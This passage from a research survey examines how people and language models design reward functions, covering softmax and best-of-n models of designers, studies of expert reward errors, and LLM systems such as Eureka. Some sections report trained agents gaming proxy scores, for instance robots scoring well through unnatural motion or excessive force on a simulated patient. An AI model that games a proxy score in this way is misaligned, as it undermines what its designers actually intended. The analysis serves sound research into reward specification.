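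*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people can predict which reward function will work better. The researchers showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same task and asked which of each pair better matched an expert's preferences. The practitioners could watch 12 clips of agents that the expert had ranked, but they could not train an agent. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with that reward function performed better on the true objective. The practitioners were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

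Practitioners did much better when they saw a score that measures how far a reward function agrees with the expert's ranking. Suppose an expert ranks four ways of driving from best to worst: arriving safely, staying parked, driving with a 10% risk of a crash, and certainly crashing. A reward function that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing values the risky drive at 4, above staying parked. It agrees with the expert on five of the six pairs and disagrees on one. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When practitioners saw this score for each reward function, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and a chart of the two rankings raised the figure to 95%. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses such a score to filter reward functions that a language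 model proposes.

The percentages from Muslimani and colleagues allow a rough estimate of β, although the study did not fit a softmax rule. With two options, 65% corresponds to β times the value gap being 0.62, and 93% corresponds to 2.6. If the true values were similar in both conditions, β was about four times as high with the score as without it. β therefore depends partly on the designer's tools, so an observer cannot treat it as a fixed trait of the designer.

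Three of the 11 practitioners made no mistakes even without the score, while six did no better than chance. If all 11 had the same 65% probability of getting each of their four choices right, about two would be expected to make no mistakes and about five to do no better than chance. The study is therefore too small to show whether designers differ in reliability.

Even a designer who tests a proxy learns only how one kind of agent responds to it. Booth and colleagues trained agents with all 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. When they repeated this with a different discount factor, which changes how much later rewards count, the rankings were almost uncorrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical order. A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, two rankings agree on only about 54% of pairs.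 Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect.

The experts' designs were also fitted to particular agents. Twenty-two experts had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. The team retested all of these experts' reward functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward function did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, a reward function that P20 had rejected kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 of every 200 steps, compared with 0.2 for the one P20 submitted.

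The 68% figure partly reflects a generous definition. A rejected reward function counted as clearly better if it gained four steps in every 200 with at least one of three algorithms. Still, an observer who assumes a different agent from the one the designer tested may wrongly conclude that the designer made a bad mistake.

### Judging by the training environment

The gap between 83% and 47% in the hungry-agent experiment fits the idea that designers judge a proxy by the situations they test it in. The program placed food and water at random each time an expert trained a new agent. Eight of the 12 possible layouts were easy ones, with food and water in adjacent corners. If all layouts were equally likely, an expert who tested a reward function only once had a two-in-three chance of seeing an easy layout. Booth and colleagues see the gap as support for inverse reward design because it shows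 that a reward function can reflect what the designer wants well in some environments and poorly in others.

But the gap would probably have appeared even if the experts had never tested anything. Longer walks expose smaller faults, as P25's reward function shows, so someone who set the four numbers slightly wrong at random would also fail more often in the hard layouts. The instructions also told the experts to design a reward that worked in every layout, so they were supposed to have the hard layouts in mind, and about half of them failed there anyway. The mushroom experiment is better evidence for this assumption because the guides' choices changed when the researchers changed the situations.

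Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, such as a car that circles forever to collect rewards for progress. They suggest that designers would have noticed such behaviour in trials and fixed the reward. The softmax rule predicts this pattern for mistakes that testing reveals.

Published reward functions for driving often had faults that trials did not reveal. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a reward function gives one point per kilometre and subtracts ten for a crash. A car that crashes after 50 kilometres earns 40 points and a parked car earns none, so the crash ranks higher. Of the nine published reward functions for which the team could make this comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. Someone who tunes a reward function by comparing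 one moving car with another may never notice this.

The two reward functions that passed did badly on a harder test. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored it below a parked car. For all nine, that crash rate was higher than the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. For the strictest function, it was 2,000 times the estimate.

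### Random slips and shared habits

The driving results also show that the designers' errors had something in common rather than being random. All nine reward functions were too lenient about crashes. If each were as likely to be too strict as too lenient, there would be only a 1 in 512 chance of that happening. Leaving out the one written for a racing game, where crashes matter less, makes the chance 1 in 256.

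One possible reason for a low crash penalty is that the agent is still weak. If the penalty is very high, an agent that has not yet learned to drive may learn never to move, so a designer who wants it to practise has a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues recommend starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves, so that the final reward function reflects what the designer wants. As with the penalty for changing lanes, the reward function alone does not show whether its designer was compensating for a weak agent.

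Booth and colleagues identified a shared cause of error more directly by asking their experts to think aloud. Like P25, 83% chose rewards by considering how good it was to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time, so that a small reward it can collect forever may be worth more than a large one it has to work for. Booth and colleagues consider this short-sighted approach the main cause of the invalid reward functions. Earlier research had found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

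The habit did not always lead to failure. Of the 30 experts, 83% had it and 47% wrote reward functions that worked in every layout, so at least nine must have done both. When the habit did cause an error, designers tended to reward a means to the goal too much. Being free of thirst is only a means to eating, and rewarding it for its own sake encourages the agent to stay by the water. Marklund and colleagues' traveller, who queues forever at the airport, has the same problem.

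The experts and the mushroom guides may have been doing something similar. Both seem to have treated a proxy partly as a statement of what is good, although its effect depends on what someone else will do with it. Noisy-rational models assume that designers consider only the effect. If many designers are partly trying to describe their values, then P25's 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty is an honest description of how good that state is, but the agent does not use the number that way.

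The evidence therefore contradicts the assumption of random error more clearly than any other part of the model, but how much this matters in practice is less certain. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a softmax rule can approximate many systematic biases, and improve inference, if the observer estimates β from data. But in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), a model that allows for consistent departures from the best policy predicted people's behaviour better than the usual softmax rule did. Both papers studied people acting or giving feedback, not people writing reward functions.

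An estimated β can help the observer decide how far to trust designers in general. If P25's mistake is common, a lower β will keep the observer from inferring too much from any one reward function. But the observer can't learn from β that designers tend to overvalue being free of thirst, or which way to correct for it. That requires a base distribution that makes rewards like P25's more probable from the start. The reward functions that Booth and colleagues collected would be a natural place to begin, since the true objective is known and the data include the ones that the experts tried and rejected.

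### Choosing what to predict

Data scientists often lack the clear objective that the experts in these experiments had. To build a model that predicts which patients need extra care, they have to choose a *target variable*, a recorded quantity that stands in for need. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they make this choice.

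The interviewees weighed five things: whether a variable measured what it was supposed to, how accurately a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, whether it would work at other sites, and what it would cost to obtain. Only the first resembles true value in a noisy-rational model. Most interviewees began with the data they had, tried a target, found something wrong with it and changed it. They rarely decided on an ideal measure first.

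One data scientist wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes and started with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function. This measure was so closely related to the biological markers in the data that the model may not have been predicting anything new. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said that a model for use in a clinic would need to meet a higher standard.

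In this case, the data scientist cared about showing that a method worked, and the data happened to favour kidneys. An observer who inferred the objective from the proxy would wrongly conclude that the data scientist cared about kidneys.

Other designers combined measures or borrowed them. One estimated students' work ethic from the gap between their school grades and the grades their test scores would predict. Another, who worked on reading software, had proper test results for only a few schools, so they used pupils' performance on an early lesson after checking that it predicted the test results reasonably well. A third proposed judging university applicants by whether they were likely to get a grade average above 3.0, because other teams had used that target. Copying a target in this way adds no independent evidence that it is a good one.

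A data scientist can also decide that no proxy is good enough. One interviewee had built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered tests only for patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The interviewee could not solve this problem and dropped the project. The softmax rule can represent that decision only if the choice set includes the option of choosing no proxy.

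The objective may change while designers are choosing a proxy. Passi and Barocas (2019) spent 18 months observing a corporate data science team. According to Guerdan and colleagues, they found that the team repeatedly redefined its prediction task as it learned what data were available and which outcomes it could predict. They describe the process as a negotiation between the team's goals and a workable task. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer starts with a true objective and then looks for a proxy for it. If a team settles on both together, an observer may be trying to infer an objective that nobody held at the start.

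The best-known example of a harmful target variable comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

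This problem, unlike the lava, was present in the training environment, since the records already contained patients with low costs and high needs. Checking how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed the problem, because it could predict cost well and still misjudge need. Noisy-rational models assume that designers can at least roughly judge a proxy's results by their true objective. Designers who can judge the results only by the proxy can miss a serious mistake as easily as a small one.

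### Paying for a better proxy

Since designers care about cost and convenience, an obvious way to improve the model is to subtract them from the proxy's true value:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta\,(V(\tilde r) - C(\tilde r))}$$

C is whatever the designer gives up by choosing the proxy, measured on the same scale as true value. Suppose the dirt proxy in the yard needs a sensor to detect grass, which costs the equivalent of 1.5 points. The table gives the probability of choosing each proxy at β = 1.

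| Designer | Sensor | Dirt proxy | Grass proxy | Idle proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants grass spared | Free | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Wants grass spared | Costs 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 |
| Wants speed | Free | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| Wants speed | Costs 1.5 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.044 |

When the sensor's cost is included, most designers who want to spare the grass still choose the grass proxy, which sends the robot across it, because that proxy is cheaper. An observer who knows about the cost will therefore treat this choice as weaker evidence that the designer wants speed. If speed and sparing the grass are equally probable at first, seeing the grass proxy raises the probability of speed to 0.61, compared with 0.73 when the sensor is free. Seeing the dirt proxy raises the probability of sparing the grass to 0.83 rather than 0.73, because the designer chose it despite the extra cost.

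The danger is that an observer who can choose the costs freely can explain any set of probabilities above zero. Suppose that designers who want the grass spared pick the idle proxy 80% of the time, the grass proxy 15% and the dirt proxy 5%. The formula predicts those percentages at β = 1 if the dirt proxy costs 5.8 points, the grass proxy costs 3.7 and the idle proxy costs nothing, even though the choices seem to contradict the model. Giving each proxy its own cost is mathematically equivalent to using a base distribution, and it gives the observer as many adjustable numbers as there are proxies.

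The model becomes testable again if the researcher compares designers with different aims. The sensor costs the same whether a designer wants speed or wants the grass spared, so its cost cancels in the comparison. At β = 1, the odds of choosing the dirt proxy over the grass proxy are e^(2β), or 7.4, times as high for the designer who wants the grass spared as for the one who wants speed, whether the sensor costs 1.5 points or nothing. For the dirt proxy against the idle proxy, the ratio under the model must be e^β, or 2.7. If an experiment found 7.4 for both, no set of costs would make the model fit.

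This test works only if costs do not depend on the aim. Some costs, such as the price of a sensor, don't. But several people whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed said they would accept a rougher measure when little was at stake and would be stricter when the consequences were serious. Their tolerance for a flawed proxy was part of their aim, so an observer could not treat it as fixed.

Another safeguard is to measure the costs before looking at the choices, as in a design method that Shi and Knox propose. The designer lists the measurable outcomes that matter, gives each a cost, and draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which. An outcome counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. The method then finds the combination with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. For example, if braking and turning are the only causes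 of passengers' discomfort, the designer can either survey passengers or measure both braking and turning. If the survey costs 5 and each measurement costs 1, the method picks the two measurements.

Shi and Knox offer this as advice to designers, not as a description of what designers do, and the method involves no randomness. But it could be used to predict designers' choices. If designers weigh costs this way, making one measurement cheaper should change which proxies they choose, by an amount the researcher can calculate in advance.

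One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees would not go ahead with a model whose accuracy fell below 0.7 on a standard scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A penalty for low accuracy would not capture this rule, because a proxy that measured the right thing well enough could still make up for the penalty. Interviewees tended to be flexible about whether a target measured the right thing and strict about accuracy. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy is easier to reduce to one number. To model a designer with a firm cut-off, an observer would have to remove every proxy that fails it from the choice set before applying the softmax rule. The removed proxies could include the one that best matched what the designer wanted.

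## Proposing and selecting: search models and language models as designers

The experts in the hungry-agent experiment each tried only about four reward functions, although the softmax rule would model them as choosing among thousands. In a search model, the designer thinks of a few proxies, tries them and keeps the best, as these experts did.

### Best of n

In *best-of-n* selection, the designer draws n proxies independently from a *proposal distribution*, which gives the probability that each proxy comes to mind, and keeps the one with the highest true value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of each result when no two options tie:

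$$P(\tilde r) = F(\tilde r)^n - F^-(\tilde r)^n$$

F is the probability that a single proposal is no better than r̃, and F⁻ is the probability that it is worse. The winner is no better than r̃ only if all n proposals are no better than r̃, which has probability Fⁿ. Subtracting (F⁻)ⁿ, the probability that all n are worse, gives the probability that r̃ wins.

Suppose the designer who wants the grass spared is equally likely to propose each of the yard's three proxies. With two proposals, the grass proxy is selected with probability (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.333. The table compares the results for several numbers of proposals, n, with the softmax rule.

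| Rule | Dirt proxy | Grass proxy | Idle proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Best of 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Best of 3 | 0.704 | 0.259 | 0.037 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Best of 8 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.0002 |
| Softmax, β = 3.2 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |

A designer who judges perfectly but considers only three random proxies chooses almost exactly like one who considers every proxy and judges with β = 1, so nobody could tell them apart from the proxies they choose in this yard.

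The two models give different predictions when the proxies' values change but their order does not. If the grass proxy were worth 2.9 instead of 2, it would be nearly as good as the best proxy, and the softmax rule with β = 1 would raise its probability from 0.259 to 0.463. Best of 3 would leave it at 0.259. If the idle proxy were a catastrophe worth −100, the softmax rule would almost never choose it, but best of 3 would still choose it once in 27 times, whenever all three proposals were idle. In a search model, a severe mistake is therefore rare only if the designer usually proposes something better.

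In a search model, good judgement also can't fully make up for a lack of ideas. A proxy can be chosen only if the designer proposes it, so with n proposals its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of coming up in a single proposal. Suppose the dirt proxy comes up once in 1,000 proposals, the idle proxy once in ten and the grass proxy the rest of the time. Best of 8 then returns the dirt proxy less than 1% of the time, whereas the softmax rule with the same base distribution returns it 96% of the time at β = 10.

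### Stopping at the first good enough proxy

Some designers stop at the first acceptable proxy, like the satisficer in the yard who accepted the first one with a true value of at least 2. They choose each acceptable proxy with a probability proportional to its proposal probability. If the proposal probabilities are 0.2 for dirt, 0.7 for grass and 0.1 for idle, this satisficer chooses the grass proxy 78% of the time, even though the dirt proxy is better.

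This makes the chosen proxy weaker evidence about the true objective. Designers who want speed and designers who want the grass spared would each accept either of the two proxies that reach the target. If they also share a proposal distribution, seeing the dirt proxy leaves the probability that the designer wants the grass spared at 0.5, compared with 0.731 under the softmax rule at β = 1. If designers accepted only proxies with a true value of at least 3, the dirt proxy would reveal which objective the designer had. An observer therefore has to work out how high the designer set the target, as well as what the designer wanted.

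### How closely search matches the softmax rule

Researchers have studied best-of-n closely because it is also used to choose among a language model's answers, as in Khalaf and colleagues' work on the winner's curse. The usual alternative is to train the model for higher reward, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The ideal result of that training is the softmax rule with the original model as the base distribution, so a comparison of the two methods also applies to designers.

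Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove exactly when the two agree for a single choice among options with continuous values. There must be a highest value b, and the share of proposals no better than a value v must be

$$e^{\beta (v-b)/(n-1)}$$

for every v below b. For best of 3 and β = 1, this share has to shrink by a factor of about 1.65 for each point below the best. A list of three proxies can't satisfy the condition exactly, but the yard comes fairly close. The required shares at values of 3, 2 and 0 are 1, 0.61 and 0.22, and the actual ones are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The match in the table is therefore a coincidence of the yard's numbers, and other values would break it.

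For long texts, the agreement is more general. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a text made of independent words whose rewards add up, the per-word difference between the two methods shrinks to zero if n grows exponentially with the length of the text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to texts in which each word depends on the ones before it. But a reward function's true value is not a sum over the words of its code. Leaving out one line, such as the reward for arrival, can ruin an otherwise sensible proxy, so these theorems do not show that designers who search will follow the softmax rule.

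Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on randomly generated examples, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With more than 1,000 options, the divergence did not exceed 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten options, they report only that it stayed below 0.5. This is a loose limit, since the divergence of best of 3 from purely random choice in the yard is only 0.38.

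A combined model may be more realistic than either. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that draws n options and picks one by the softmax rule. The result approaches the full softmax rule as n grows, and the divergence between them falls in proportion to 1/n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that with few proposals, the choice stays closer to the proposal distribution than it would under the full rule.

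In the yard, a designer who thinks of two proxies and chooses between them with β = 1 ends up with the dirt proxy 49% of the time, compared with 71% under the full rule. An observer who assumed the designer had considered all three proxies would estimate β at about 0.35. A low estimate of β can therefore mean that the designer thought of few proxies but judged them fairly well.

### Language models that write reward functions

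Automated reward design follows the search model almost literally. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and the system then repeated this loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a robot with each one and scores the result with a fixed measure of success at the task.
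3. It keeps the reward function with the highest score.
4. It gives GPT-4 that function, with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 revisions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this loop and repeated the search five times, producing 400 proposals. The winning reward functions beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of 29 tasks. Most correlated only weakly with the human-written functions, and a few correlated negatively, even though they worked better.

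Each round changes the distribution of proposals, so the loop does more than pick the best of 80. Two rounds of 16 proposals did better than a single round of 32. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the success scores, without the summary of each part of the reward, performance fell by an average of 28.6% on one of the two groups of tasks.

Later systems vary the loop, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 published methods into a common framework. In an example round, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The robot trained with the best one succeeded in 89% of tests, and the robot trained with the worst failed every test. Selection matters a great deal when one model's proposals for the same task vary this much. ROSKA, one of the 14 methods, keeps generating reward functions until one beats the current best, a form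 of good-enough search in which the standard rises with each improvement.

The benchmark's authors ran six of the methods on 21 tasks. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of a single winner, was the strongest overall, but few other differences were clear. They also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the robot's policy that earned the most under the proposed reward during training
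- summarising the feedback
- scoring proposals by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Most of the added machinery therefore made little measurable difference to a simple cycle of proposing, testing and keeping the best.

The value of revising depends on the task. On ten robot-arm tasks, a single round of 16 proposals was compared with several smaller rounds totaling 16. The arrangement made no clear difference on seven tasks, but the single round did worst on the other three, which were harder. The best-of-n formula, which treats proposals as independent, is therefore a fair description of the search on easy tasks, but it ignores what the designer learns from earlier failures on some hard ones.

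### What a description achieves without testing

These systems need somewhere to test their proposals. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) examines what a language model can do from a description alone. In its experiments, Gemini 3 wrote reward functions for managing a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling traffic. Each task had two true objectives with known formulas. The measure of success was the agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues had shown to practitioners, on which 1 is perfect.

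A detailed description was not enough when the objective involved a difficult trade-off. For an insulin objective that put health risks first, Gemini's reward functions scored 0.16 on average with no description. A description like one a careful person might write raised the score to 0.27. A much more detailed description, which another language model wrote after seeing the true formula, raised it only to 0.21. For the simple traffic objective of average speed, the detailed description produced a perfect score.

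The paper's own method, EARS, starts from the same descriptions, but two language models first discuss which measurable features matter. The system then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under looser rules, and prompts a language model to choose the one that better fits the description. It infers the features' weights from these choices. On the insulin objective, EARS raised the scores from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic description and from 0.21 to 0.84 with the detailed one.

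Gemini could therefore compare outcomes much more reliably than it could write weights that implied the same comparisons. Similarly, the experts could say which states were good but chose numbers that kept the hungry agent at the water. However, EARS scored below direct writing on one traffic objective with the realistic description, and it needs many more calls to the language model. All the averages come from only three runs.

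### Selecting by a measured score

In the best-of-n model, the designer keeps the proxy with the highest true value. Automated systems keep the one with the highest measured score, which is itself a proxy. If that score leaves out part of the true objective, a longer search can make the result worse.

Suppose the designer wants the grass spared but the testing program scores robots only by how quickly they reach the target. The program ranks the grass proxy first, the dirt proxy second and the idle proxy last. With equal proposals, the average true value of the winner changes as follows:

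| Proposals | Chance that the grass proxy wins | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 0.961 | 2.04 |

The search first helps by eliminating the idle proxy, which scores poorly and which the designer also dislikes. After three proposals, it mostly replaces the dirt proxy with the grass proxy. An observer who infers the designer's aim from the winning proxy will conclude that the designer wanted speed, and a longer search will make the observer more confident.

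The humanoid robots that earned high scores by moving unnaturally show the same problem in practice. In another of the benchmark's tasks, scratching a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Such results were not typical of every task. Of 75 video clips that the two raters thought largely achieved the task, 11 looked very unnatural. But a search that ranks proposals only by task success would not penalize the unnatural movement in those 11.

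Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of success might not capture what people want. They had a person describe in words how a simulated humanoid's running should improve, and used these comments in place of the automatic summary. Although the resulting robot ran a little slower than the one with the best automatic score, most of 20 people preferred it.

Some systems replace the measured score with a language model that watches video of the robot. On clips of poor performance, the judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* came about as close to the benchmark's score as the human raters did. On the best performances, its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the raters' stayed near 0.23. The judge is therefore less accurate when a search has to choose among several good proposals.

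The score also depends on when the designer measures it. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three reward functions on a difficult robot-arm task by copying a partly trained robot and briefly training each copy with a different reward. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress. Later, a reward closer to the real task won consistently. Training with the rough-progress reward first and then switching to the closer one gave an average peak success rate of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the closer one throughout, although results varied widely across the eight runs. A designer who tests proposals briefly on an untrained robot may reject the one that would have worked best in the end.

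### What the records could show

Researchers rarely know which proxies a human designer thought of and which the designer dismissed without trying. An automated system can log every proposal, its score and which one was selected. Researchers can also ask a language model for thousands of proposals for the same objective, and so estimate the proposal distribution directly instead of assuming it is uniform.

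*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* analyses some of these records by measuring how far each round's winner was from the benchmark's own reward function, which the language model had not been shown. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, and unrelated ones are about 0.7 apart. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods were at about 0.2 and the fourth at about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. Language models evidently start much closer to a sensible reward than a uniform base distribution would suggest. They may have seen these public benchmarks in training, which would make their proposals look better than they would be for a new task.

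The search found reward functions that trained better robots, but further rounds did not bring the winning functions closer to the formula that the benchmark's designers had written. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance from that formula fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Distance and score were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

Nobody appears to have used such records to compare the softmax rule with best-of-n. The final choice in systems like Eureka wouldn't help distinguish them, because a program always takes the highest score and all the randomness is in the proposals and the training. A better experiment would give a language model or a person an aim, record every proposal, and let them make the final choice. Researchers could then change the gaps between the proxies' true values while keeping their order, for example by raising the grass proxy's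 value from 2 to 2.9. A designer who searches and tests accurately should make the same choices as before. If the choices shift towards the improved proxy, the size of the gap matters, as the softmax rule predicts. The tests would have to be precise, because a designer who searches but measures badly will also confuse two nearly equal proxies.

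## How far the inference errs when the model of the designer is wrong

An observer usually has to guess a designer's β. In the yard example, suppose speed and sparing the grass are equally probable at first, and a careless designer with β = 0.5 chooses the dirt proxy. The observer should then assign a probability of 0.622 to sparing the grass, but an observer who assumes β = 3 assigns 0.953. Careless designers who want the grass spared also choose the grass proxy by mistake a third of the time, and the observer who assumes β = 3 then becomes 95% sure that they want speed.

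### Guessing and measuring β

The harm from misjudging β depends on what the robot does with its conclusion, and underestimating β is safer only when acting on a wrong conclusion would do a lot of damage. Suppose the robot can make a detour around a new lawn, worth 1 point to a designer who wants the grass spared and −10 to one who wants speed. A robot that assumes β = 3 makes the detour after seeing the dirt proxy, and it loses 3.2 points on average if the designer is careless, with a β of 0.5. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 when the designer's β is 3 skips the detour and gives up 0.5 points on average. If the detour were instead worth −2 to the designer who wants speed, overestimating β would lose 0.1 points and underestimating it would give up 0.9.

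*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends assuming a low β when β can't be measured. It argues that a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident, whether or not the person chose well. If the person chose perfectly, a low β still leaves the true reward among the best-fitting ones.

The study also tested a way to estimate β. The researchers gave simulated people four known objectives, collected five responses for each, and picked the β that made those responses most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown objective from five new responses. When the simulated people were noisy, the estimated β worked about as well as the true β and much better than assuming β = 1.

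Measuring β also helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for strongly optimistic people varied between objectives, and their behaviour did not look like softmax choice under any objective. The softmax rule fitted extremely short-sighted behaviour well, but almost equally well under every objective, so a good fit did not reveal what the person wanted.

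β also affects which kind of evidence is worth asking for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when β was low. The yard suggests why. The idle proxy does nothing to distinguish speed from sparing the grass, and a designer with β = 3 almost never picks it, but a designer with β = 0.1 picks it 28% of the time. Offering only the dirt and grass proxies prevents those wasted answers. The study did not ask anyone to write proxies, but the same reasoning favours giving careless designers a short list.

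In a test with seven people, demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery, while comparisons were easy. Measuring β separately for each type of feedback improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons. Separate measurement helped most when the system could choose which type of feedback to ask for.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary from one comparison to the next, with a lower value where a bias probably influenced the answer. An observer could treat proxies the same way and give less weight to a reward function that looks like a common mistake. Giving it less weight limits the error the bias causes but does not correct the bias.

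### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in an observer's model of a person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

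Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the person's most likely action, so the error doesn't depend on flukes.

The proof constructs a case in which a person with one particular reward is far more likely to choose the recorded actions than the model predicts. In one example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and people with that reward are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. But the recorded action is strong evidence for that reward, and an observer who relies on the model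 doesn't treat it as such.

Something similar can happen with proxies. At β = 3, the model predicts that designers who want speed and designers who want the grass spared each choose the idle proxy about once in 8,500 times. Suppose designers who want speed actually choose it 1% of the time, because they focus on the penalty for time and forget the reward for arrival. The divergence from the model is only 0.035, but an observer who sees the idle proxy should be 99% sure that the designer wants speed, whereas the model puts the probability at 50%. Exact coincidences are also more plausible in written rewards than in steering, because designers copy numbers from earlier projects.

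The second theorem concerns the average over the data that a person might produce. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred weights, and π* and π̃ are the real and assumed policies. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error. In the idle-proxy example, the inference is badly wrong only in the 1% of cases where a designer who wants speed chooses that proxy by mistake.

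The main condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the weights change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Once raising a weight starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for most behaviour, though they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. They also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best.

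The guarantee can be very loose. One version covers people who discount the future more or less than the observer assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.95 and an assumed one of 0.9, the upper bound on the divergence is 80, which is too large to be useful. The theorem is better evidence that improving a model reduces the error than that the error is small.

The experiments are consistent with that reading. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily. But they tested only models on a straight path between those two policies, so they could not have found a model that was close to the players'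 behaviour and still misleading.

For proxies, the guarantee covers only features that the designer's choice could affect. Under the softmax rule, c depends on how much each feature varies among the behaviours that the proxies produce. In a yard without lava, no proxy makes the robot cross lava, so c is zero and the guarantee sets no limit on the error in lava's weight. A single proxy also rarely identifies one best reward.

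### Which mistakes do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which mistakes in the model leave the inference sound. Their observer has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the person takes each action, and it accepts any reward function that would produce that behaviour under the model. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

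The softmax model meets the weaker standard whatever errors the person makes, as long as they take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. It meets the stronger standard only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of β. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no mistakes.

In the yard example, a wrong β can be harmless in the long run. Suppose a designer who wants the grass spared chooses many times with β = 0.5, picking the dirt proxy 55% of the time, the grass proxy 33% and the idle proxy 12%. An observer who assumes β = 3 will infer true values of 0.5, 0.33 and 0 from those frequencies. The correct values are 3, 2 and 0, so the inferred values are a sixth of the right size but in the right proportions.

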